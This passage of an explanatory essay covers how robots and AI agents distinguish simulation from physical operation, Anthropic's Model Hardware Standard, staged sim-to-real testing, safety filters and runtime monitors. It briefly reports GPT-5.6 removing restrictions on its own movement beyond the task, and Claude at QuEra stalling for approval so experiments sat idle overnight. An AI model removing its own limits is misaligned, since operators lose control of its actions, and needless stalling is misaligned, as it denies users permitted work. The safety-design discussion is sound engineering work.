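In most rows, marking something physical as simulated is more dangerous than the reverse. For the drone, this error is nearly harmless because the setting that marks the flight as simulated also blocks the motors.

### Modes that limit an industrial robot

The operating modes in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, govern how a robot arm may move when people are nearby. They don't indicate whether the arm is in a simulation or the physical world. In automatic mode, the arm runs its program at working speed while fences or sensors protect people. In manual mode, a person stands close to the arm with a handheld control, usually to teach it a movement or find a fault. The standard's long-established limit for reduced-speed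 manual operation is 250 millimetres per second. The arm moves only while the person holds a switch in its middle position, and it stops if they let go or squeeze hard in a panic.

An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second has one sixty-fourth of the kinetic energy it would have at 2 metres per second, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. The slower speed also gives a person eight times as long to step aside.

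A person selects the mode, and the robot's controller enforces it. The policy or language model that sends the commands doesn't need information about the mode. If it commands 2 metres per second in manual mode because it has misclassified the arm as simulated, the arm still won't exceed the limit. A broken cable to the handheld switch has the same effect as releasing the switch. The remaining danger is that someone selects automatic mode while a colleague is inside the fence, which leaves only the other safeguards to protect that colleague.

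### Device limits written for an AI agent

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory instruments, robot arms and other machines. It works with models from any company (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*), and Anthropic is helping manufacturers build it into new devices.

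Each device gets a driver, software that translates between the agent and the machine. The driver accepts simple commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or set one. It also contains tags in which users describe the device in ordinary language, including facts the agent couldn't find in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these tags to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. A manufacturer can use it to limit the speeds and angles of a heavy arm, according to TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

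Anthropic describes these limits as enforced, which would make them more like a robot's manual mode than a prompt. The only published evidence comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers connected an arm, a liquid dispenser, a plate reader and cameras, then created six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis on the blog of the software company noze, reports that the system blocked the operation before anything moved in all six cases. Six successes are a good start but weak evidence. If the faults were a random sample, the system could miss up to 39% of such faults and still have a 5% chance of catching six in a row.

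A list of limits also covers only the dangers someone thought to write down. At the biotechnology company Genentech, bubbles in a protein solution caused errors, and Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which made more bubbles. Each attempt was presumably within the device's limits. Claude changed its approach after the researchers told it the cause.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any marking for simulated devices. The full specification may contain one, but noze found on 29 August that Anthropic had not yet published it. The omission would matter once developers began rehearsing experiments in software. They would probably give a simulated arm the same driver as the physical one, so that code tested in simulation would run unchanged on the physical arm. An agent that read the reference files for both arms would then find the same weight, speeds and limits.

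Users could write "this arm is simulated" in a tag, since the tags accept any text, but the statement would become false if somebody copied the file to the physical arm. The agent may also be absent when the distinction matters, because MHS lets agents write scripts for long or fast tasks, which the devices then carry out without the agent. An agent could write a script for a simulated arm, and a technician could later run it on the physical arm. The driver therefore has to check which arm it is controlling when the script runs.

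Such files may soon have a legal role in Europe. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which covers safety functions based on AI, applies from 20 January 2027. TNW argues that a file limiting an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, and that manufacturers of some high-risk machines will no longer be able to certify such functions themselves.

### When a "simulation" message is good enough

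The earlier rule for risking damage sets a limit on *p*, the probability that the world is physical. An action with gain *B* and physical harm *H* has an average result of *B* − *pH*, so it is worth taking only if

*p* < *B*/*H*

With *B* = 1 and *H* = 10,000, the probability that the world is physical has to be below 1 in 10,000. Suppose one in every 1,000 "simulation" messages a robot receives is wrong. The average result per run is then 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −9. Over 1,000 runs, the robot gains 1,000 but causes one accident, which subtracts 10,000. The message would have to be ten times as reliable to break even.

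The share of false messages also depends on how often the robot is in a simulator. Suppose operators forget to change the setting from "simulation" in one of every 1,000 physical runs, and simulated runs always have the right setting. Bayes' rule then gives the following results.

| Share of runs that are physical | False "simulation" messages | Average result of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 99,001 | +0.9 |
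| 50% | 1 in 1,001 | −9 |
| 99% | 1 in 11 | −900 |

The operators are equally careful in every row. In a laboratory that runs mostly simulations, a "simulation" message is reliable enough. On a factory robot that hardly ever runs in a simulator, it is wrong about one time in eleven. Physical runs are 99 times as common there as simulated ones, so even rare mistakes produce about one false "simulation" message for every ten true ones. A flag that worked well during development can therefore become dangerous after deployment.

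It would also be hard to prove that a message is reliable enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 "simulation" messages are false, someone would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no errors.

A second signal can help if it fails for different reasons. Suppose again that one "simulation" message in 1,000 is false, and the robot acts only when a second signal also indicates simulation. The action is worth taking if the second signal is wrong less than one time in ten when the first is wrong. Two settings in the same configuration file would not meet that threshold, because copying the file to the physical robot would make both wrong at once. A setting checked against a voltmeter on the motors' power supply probably would meet it.

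Developers can reduce the harm instead of the uncertainty. If a speed limit lowers *H* from 10,000 to 100, the message that is wrong one time in 1,000 becomes good enough, with an average result of 0.9. The limit has to hold when the message is wrong, so the message must not be able to switch it off.

### What caution costs

If the agent holds back whenever it could do harm, it gives up a gain of 1 in each of the 999 runs that are simulated and avoids a net loss of 9,999 in the one that isn't. This is well worth it for a finished robot, but much less so during training, when a policy may need thousands of simulated collisions to learn how to avoid them.

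The quantum computing company QuEra had a problem of this kind with physical equipment. It used MHS to let Claude improve the recovery of a laser that had lost its frequency. The finished script restored the laser in 695 of 700 tests without an agent. But during development, Claude often stopped to wait for a person's approval before steps it rated as even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. QuEra's team still preferred too much caution to too little, and could accept the delays because pausing a laser experiment only wastes time.

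During training, developers can avoid most of the downside by running the simulator on a computer with no connection to any motor, telephone line or outside network, instead of leaving the decision to the agent. Somebody has to check that the computer is isolated, but one check can cover millions of episodes. Neither Anthropic nor its partner made this check before their cybersecurity tests.

### What a reliable signal needs

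The decision is harder on a computer that can reach both a simulator and a physical robot, and the design of the signal matters most there. The agent must not be able to set the signal. In the warehouse experiment, GPT-5.6 removed restrictions on its own movement in some runs, although the delivery didn't require it. Such a model could easily alter a setting like *use_sim_time*, which software can change while the robot is running. MHS gives agents access through a command line and code files, so a simulation marking and the limits would both have to be stored where those tools can't change them.

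A monitor outside the agent should also compare the simulation signal with the hardware, because motors with power could move even when the signal is "simulation". The monitor has to measure the power supply directly, since a simulator can also generate the joint readings that the agent receives. A key-operated switch that cuts the motors' power and sends the simulation signal in the same turn would be better still. Nobody could then send that signal and leave the motors on unless the switch failed.

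A simulation message should expire unless it is renewed. The Common Alerting Protocol lets senders give alerts an expiry time, and a drone's heartbeat message loses its value when new ones stop arriving. The ROS 2 setting does not expire. If somebody deletes it, the code records it as missing but leaves the node's clock source unchanged. The Taiwanese missile console also kept its old mode through a restart. A better message might be valid for ten seconds and be sent every second, so that the robot would return to its physical settings within ten seconds of the simulator being unplugged. The robot would have to count those seconds on a steady clock, because a simulated clock stops when the simulator is paused, and the message would not expire.

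The message also needs to specify what is simulated, because a single label cannot describe a test that mixes simulated and physical parts. It should state, for each device, whether its readings are simulated and whether commands to it have physical effects. For example, "Camera images simulated, left arm powered, right arm disconnected" is only a few words longer than a single label. Outsiders may also send false signals on purpose. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that Anthropic's announcement gives no details of how MHS would authenticate agents or protect drivers from tampering.

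If the signal is missing, out of date or in conflict with another one, the agent should assume that its actions have physical effects. In the calculation above, with *H* = 10,000, even a 1% chance that the world is physical makes the average result −99, and the chance is usually higher than that when the signal is missing.

This default applies to the effects of the agent's actions, and extending it to every threat the agent perceives would be dangerous. Saratoga's launcher crew were right that their missiles were live, but they fired because they also believed the attack was real. A robot that receives an unmarked report of an intruder should assume that its arm can injure a person, but that is no reason to assume that the intruder exists. While it waits for confirmation, it can usually lock a door or ask an operator, since both are easy to undo. Real emergencies sometimes leave no time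 for that, and then no default is safe for both real threats and false ones. A hospital or a warning centre would need to send its real alarms through a channel that exercises never use.

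## Moving an agent onto hardware in stages

Even if a robot treats every command as physical, its developer cannot know before it moves which of the simulator's errors will matter. The usual solution is to replace the simulated parts of the system with real ones, one at a time. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of test tracks for self-driving cars and test warehouses for four-legged robots, where engineers try out a machine in realistic but controlled conditions before they release it.

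### A delivery cart in five stages

The example in this section is a hypothetical delivery cart. A policy drives it along hospital corridors at up to 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s². Companies divide the stages in different ways.

The simulator has no physical hardware, so most errors there come from the policy, such as ignoring a person who steps out of a doorway. The developer counts deliveries, collisions and near misses over many loads, floors and layouts, and adds faults such as a blocked camera. If there are collisions, the developer trains the policy further. Any software that will later override the policy should already be running in the simulator, because a policy that first encounters overrides on hardware may respond badly to them.

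The hardware-in-the-loop test adds the cart's own computer, control software and cables, while the motors stay disconnected. Commands can arrive late, messages can get lost, and one program may send centimetres to another that expects metres. The worst delay matters more than the average. If a command usually takes 0.05 seconds to get through but occasionally takes 0.3, the cart will sometimes travel 60 cm at full speed before it responds. The developer also unplugs a sensor to check that the software orders a stop. If the delays are too long for the policy, the developer adds them to the simulator and retrains the policy there.

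Next, a person or an older controller drives the cart while the policy receives the real camera images and computes commands that the cart doesn't carry out. Engineers call this shadow mode. The sensors, corridors and pedestrians are now real, so glare and glass doors can cause errors for the first time. Software logs each time the policy's command differs from the driver's, and somebody reviews the serious cases, such as the driver braking where the policy would have sped up. If these keep occurring, engineers train the policy again with the recorded scenes added to its training data.

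Shadow mode cannot show where the policy's own mistakes lead. Steering one degree too far left looks harmless in the log, because the driver keeps the cart in the middle of the corridor. If the policy were driving and didn't correct itself, the cart would be 17 cm off course after 10 metres.

The policy then drives, but the motor electronics limit the force and cap the speed at 0.25 metres per second. The policy now has to cope with how its own commands make wheels slip and loads shift. The cart's stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration, or 1.6 cm at 0.25 metres per second, 6 cm at 0.5, 25 cm at 1 and 1 metre at 2. The developer measures the real distance on every kind of floor and doubles the speed limit only when the measurements match the calculation. If the cart stops further away than calculated or makes unplanned contact, the developer returns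 it to the previous limit, or to the simulator if the simulator's friction was wrong.

Errors that depend on speed, heat, wear or rare events can appear in full operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that frequent interventions by safety software can indicate shrinking safety margins even when no single event counts as a failure. If a cart needed two emergency stops a day in March and ten a day in June, it should return to reduced speed until somebody finds out why. A retrained policy should start again in the simulator, because it may fail in situations the old one handled.

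People decide when the policy moves to the next stage. The cart's speed limit, like the one in an industrial robot's manual mode, holds even if the policy receives a false world label.

### A command that needed a limit

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. That team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed for the table, but the event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it did any damage. Anthropic blames a human arithmetic error, though Claude had written much of the team's program.

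The robot carried out the command correctly, and the same command would have been harmless in an empty simulated room. A label reading "physical" would not have shortened the walk. The robot needed a limit based on its distance from the nearest obstacle.

A safety filter can impose such a limit. It checks each command on its way from the policy to the motors and replaces any that would take the robot out of a set of safe states. The developer defines this set with a function *h*(*x*), which is zero or positive when the state *x* is safe and negative when it isn't. The function is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one available command for which

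d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly well inside the safe set, but not to fall at all at the edge. If the policy's command violates the condition, the filter sends the closest command that satisfies it.

Earlier conditions restricted the system only at the edge of the set. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains that the newer condition applies throughout the set, which lets a filter intervene gradually. The newer condition is still minimally restrictive, which means roughly that if any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, the condition can be met with a suitable *α*.

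For the cart, let *d* be the distance to a line half a metre in front of the nearest obstacle, and let the command *u* be the cart's acceleration. Setting *h* = *d* would not work, because *d* shrinks at the current speed *v*, which *u* cannot change instantly. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023), which is about cars that follow one another, deals with this problem by deriving a second function from the first. For the cart it is enough to subtract the braking distance:

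*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

Then d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*. With *α*(*h*) = *kh* and *k* = 1 per second, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1)

At 2 metres per second, with *a* = 2 m/s², the filter allows the following.

| Distance to the line | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

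If the policy tries to speed up 3 metres from the line, the filter holds the speed constant. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so a cart that starts in a safe state will stop at or before the line if the distance, speed and braking figures are right. A robot dog with the same brakes and filter, walking at one metre per second, would start slowing down 1.25 metres from the line, even if it had been told to walk for an hour.

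### When the filter's figures are wrong

Suppose the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 m/s². When the cart is moving at 2 m/s and is 1.5 metres from the line, the filter calculates *h* = 0.5 and treats the state as safe, but the cart needs 2 metres to stop and uses up the whole half-metre margin. If the distance reading is also 0.1 seconds old, the cart hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s. Glass is a worse problem, because the depth camera on Chua's robot did not detect an office's glass wall, and a filter using it would have measured the distance to whatever stood behind the glass.

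Even so, filters can make a large difference on real robots. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports physical tests in which unfiltered diffusion policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time and broke a safety constraint in every run. With a filter that slows the robot down but keeps it on the policy's planned path, they broke none. A control barrier function that pushed the robot away from danger often left it in positions unlike any in its training data, and the policy could not recover. The barrier condition doesn't account for whether a learned policy can continue from a safe position.

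A learned filter can even make a robot less safe. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports the share of runs that were safe in two tasks with soft objects:

| Filter | Transporting | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Trained in advance, then fixed | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Adapted while the policy ran | 80.2% | 63.6% |

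The fixed filter did not fit the policy and surroundings it was used with. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses a similar problem in filters trained inside a learned world model. Its method adjusts the filter based on the size of the model's prediction errors. Both tests, one with a car and one with a robot arm, were simulated.

Stronger intervention also reduces performance. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) compares several filter strengths in simulation for a robot hand that turns objects. With the strongest filter, the hand generally went longest before dropping the object but reached the fewest goals. The loss in performance was small for a knife, a light bulb and a wine glass, and largest for a rubber duck. For the real hand, the researchers chose a middle setting that prevented most of the same drops with a much smaller loss. A developer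 might reasonably use a stronger filter for the wine glass than for the duck.

### Stopping when the motion looks wrong

A wet floor does reveal itself once the cart starts to slip. A prediction-error monitor uses a model to predict where each command should take the robot, then stops the robot if

|*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x̂*<sub>t</sub>| > *τ*

where *x̂*<sub>t</sub> is the predicted position at time *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> the measured one and *τ* the threshold. It doesn't have to identify the cause, so it can catch faults that nobody thought of. But it would not have helped in Project Fetch, where the robot moved as commanded.

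Suppose the monitor checks the cart ten times a second, and in normal driving the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1 cm. Then a wheel starts to slip while the cart is travelling at about 2 metres per second, and the gap between predicted and measured position grows by 10 cm a second.

| Threshold | False stops in normal driving | Time to detect the slip | Distance travelled by then |
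|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 97 an hour | 0.3 s | 0.6 m |
| 4 cm | 2.3 an hour | 0.4 s | 0.8 m |
| 5 cm | 1 in 48 hours | 0.5 s | 1.0 m |
| 6 cm | 1 in 14,000 hours | 0.6 s | 1.2 m |

The cart then needs at least another metre to brake. With the 5 cm threshold, the monitor therefore prevents a collision only if the obstacle was more than 2 metres away when the wheel began to slip.

Too many false stops are dangerous because staff will learn to restart the cart without looking. If the wheels slip once in 100 hours, the 4 cm threshold produces about 230 false stops for every correct one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists such alert overload among the ways monitors fail. It recommends specifying a response, a deadline and a responsible authority for every condition a robot monitors.

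Waiting for several large errors in a row can improve the tradeoff between fast detection and false stops. A monitor that stops the cart after three consecutive errors above 3 cm also takes about 0.5 seconds to detect the slip, but it makes only one false stop in 1,400 hours. That rate depends heavily on the errors being independent. Real sensor errors often last for several readings, so the developer should set the threshold from errors recorded in shadow mode and at reduced speed.

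*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) controls false alarms over a whole episode instead of at each check. Its monitor collects evidence that a learned barrier function no longer holds. If the function is in fact valid, the probability of a false alarm by step *t* is at most

*αA*<sup>−(*K* − *t*)</sup>

where *K* is the maximum number of steps, *α* is now the false-alarm limit for the whole episode, and *A* is a number of at least 1 that the developer chooses. With *α* = 5% and *A*<sup>*K*</sup> = 10, the limit starts at 0.5% and rises to 5% by the end. The price is that the monitor needs stronger evidence early on, so it may detect an early fault later.

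Two other studies from 2026 examine how to score monitors. *ReAP* (2026) measures accuracy, false alarms and warning time together, in simulation and on real robots. Accuracy alone would be a poor guide, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time on a robot that fails in 1% of runs. *RESCUE* (2026) scores each monitor together with the action that follows the alarm, since an alarm is useful only while that action can still work. Its tests ran in simulation and all 262 failures were timeouts, so the results don't show whether this approach prevents damage.

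### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

The formula for the cart works because one distance describes the danger. A robot that navigates unfamiliar rooms by camera has no such formula, so Hsu and colleagues had the robot learn when to override its own navigation. They trained two policies in simulation, a performance policy that steers the robot toward the target and a backup policy that steers it away from obstacles. A third network, the safety critic, estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle after a proposed action. If the estimate is too close, the backup policy's action replaces the proposed one. The critic learns from distances, so near misses also help train it, whereas the earlier methods it was compared with learned only from whether a collision occurred.

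Between simulation and deployment came a stage called Lab, in which the robot trained further in surroundings more like its destination, with the backup policy active from the start. This stage also produced a guarantee for rooms the robot had not seen. In its basic form, the guarantee states that with probability 1 − *δ*,

*R*<sub>new</sub> ≥ *R*<sub>Lab</sub> − √[(*D* + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)) / (2*N*)]

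*R*<sub>new</sub> is the expected success rate in new rooms, *R*<sub>Lab</sub> is the average success rate in *N* Lab rooms, and *D* measures how much Lab training changed the robot's mixture of policies. Even with *D* = 0 and *δ* = 1%, the guaranteed success rate is about 20 percentage points below the Lab average for 100 rooms and 7 points below for 1,000. Few research groups can furnish 1,000 real rooms, so this team's Lab was another, more realistic simulation.

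The physical tests used a four-legged robot in ten indoor locations, with three runs in each. The guaranteed minimum rates were 70.1% for reaching the target and 70.8% for avoiding collisions. The robot reached the target in 23 of 30 runs and avoided collisions in 26. A similar method without a backup policy scored 13 on both measures, and a rival method with its own safety critic scored 20. In one location, the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the middle of the room, and the robot failed to reach the target in all three runs. A less cautious threshold let it reach the target there.

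The results are consistent with the guarantee, though 30 runs are a weak test of it. The guarantee also holds only if the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. And a 70.8% guarantee would allow collisions in nearly three of every ten runs, far too many for a home with children, which is one of the settings Hsu and colleagues have in mind.

### Learning on the robot itself

Training on the physical robot can correct errors that no simulator contains, but every update may also make the policy worse. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, limit how much the policy can change. They freeze the weights *W*<sub>0</sub> that each layer of the network learned in simulation and train only a small correction, so the layer uses

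*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *BA*

where *B* is a single column of numbers and *A* a single row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, this means training 512 numbers instead of 65,536.

A safety trigger checks the robot's state at every step. If the robot is about to tilt too far, a separate recovery policy takes over and returns it to a stable standing position. The robot was a four-legged Unitree Go2. The table gives the number of falls and crashes during training, averaged over four runs.

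| Training method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no protection | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights, with trigger and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Small correction, with trigger and recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

For jumping, the trigger and recovery policy account for most of the improvement. The starting policy was deliberately fragile, which probably raised the counts for the other methods. The paper doesn't make clear whether these failures happened on the physical robot or in a second simulator that stood in for it. Its text also gives 27 failures where the table gives 17.5. Its headline result, a 46.5% reduction in training time, is the average of two simulator results, 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping.

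The physical evidence is narrower. In an hour of training on the real robot, the average score for jumping rose from −19 to −7 with the small correction, but levelled off near −15 when all the weights were trainable, even with the trigger and recovery policy. This suggests that the method works on hardware, though the scores don't show how often the robot fell.

People set the limits that define the robot's safe states. Daneshmand and colleagues report that learning these limits in simulation alone was often ineffective, because the learned limits didn't match real contacts. Hsu's safety critic was trained entirely in simulation, so it may have the same weakness.

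### Faults that slow trials miss

A robot can pass every slow trial and still have a fault that appears only at full speed. Aljalbout and colleagues point out, for example, that a drop in battery voltage matters most when the robot is working at its limit. A cart moving at 0.25 metres per second may never draw enough current to reveal a weak battery. Some vibrations also occur only near a particular speed, so raising the limit from 1 to 2 metres per second in one step could miss them.

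Developers can reduce this risk by driving the cart at full speed in an empty hall, with a nearly flat battery and foam figures in place of people. They can also raise the speed limit in smaller steps at higher speeds, where each extra 0.1 metres per second adds about 10 cm to the stopping distance, compared with about 1.5 cm at low speeds.

Some movements can't be done slowly. A robot can't jump at a quarter of its normal speed, because it would not leave the ground, and a drone can't hover with a quarter of its normal thrust. Such machines need soft landings, tethers or nets instead of a speed limit. Stopping is also a poor emergency response, since a drone that cuts its motors falls and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may topple. Their monitors have to trigger a landing or a recovery movement, and that response needs testing on hardware too.
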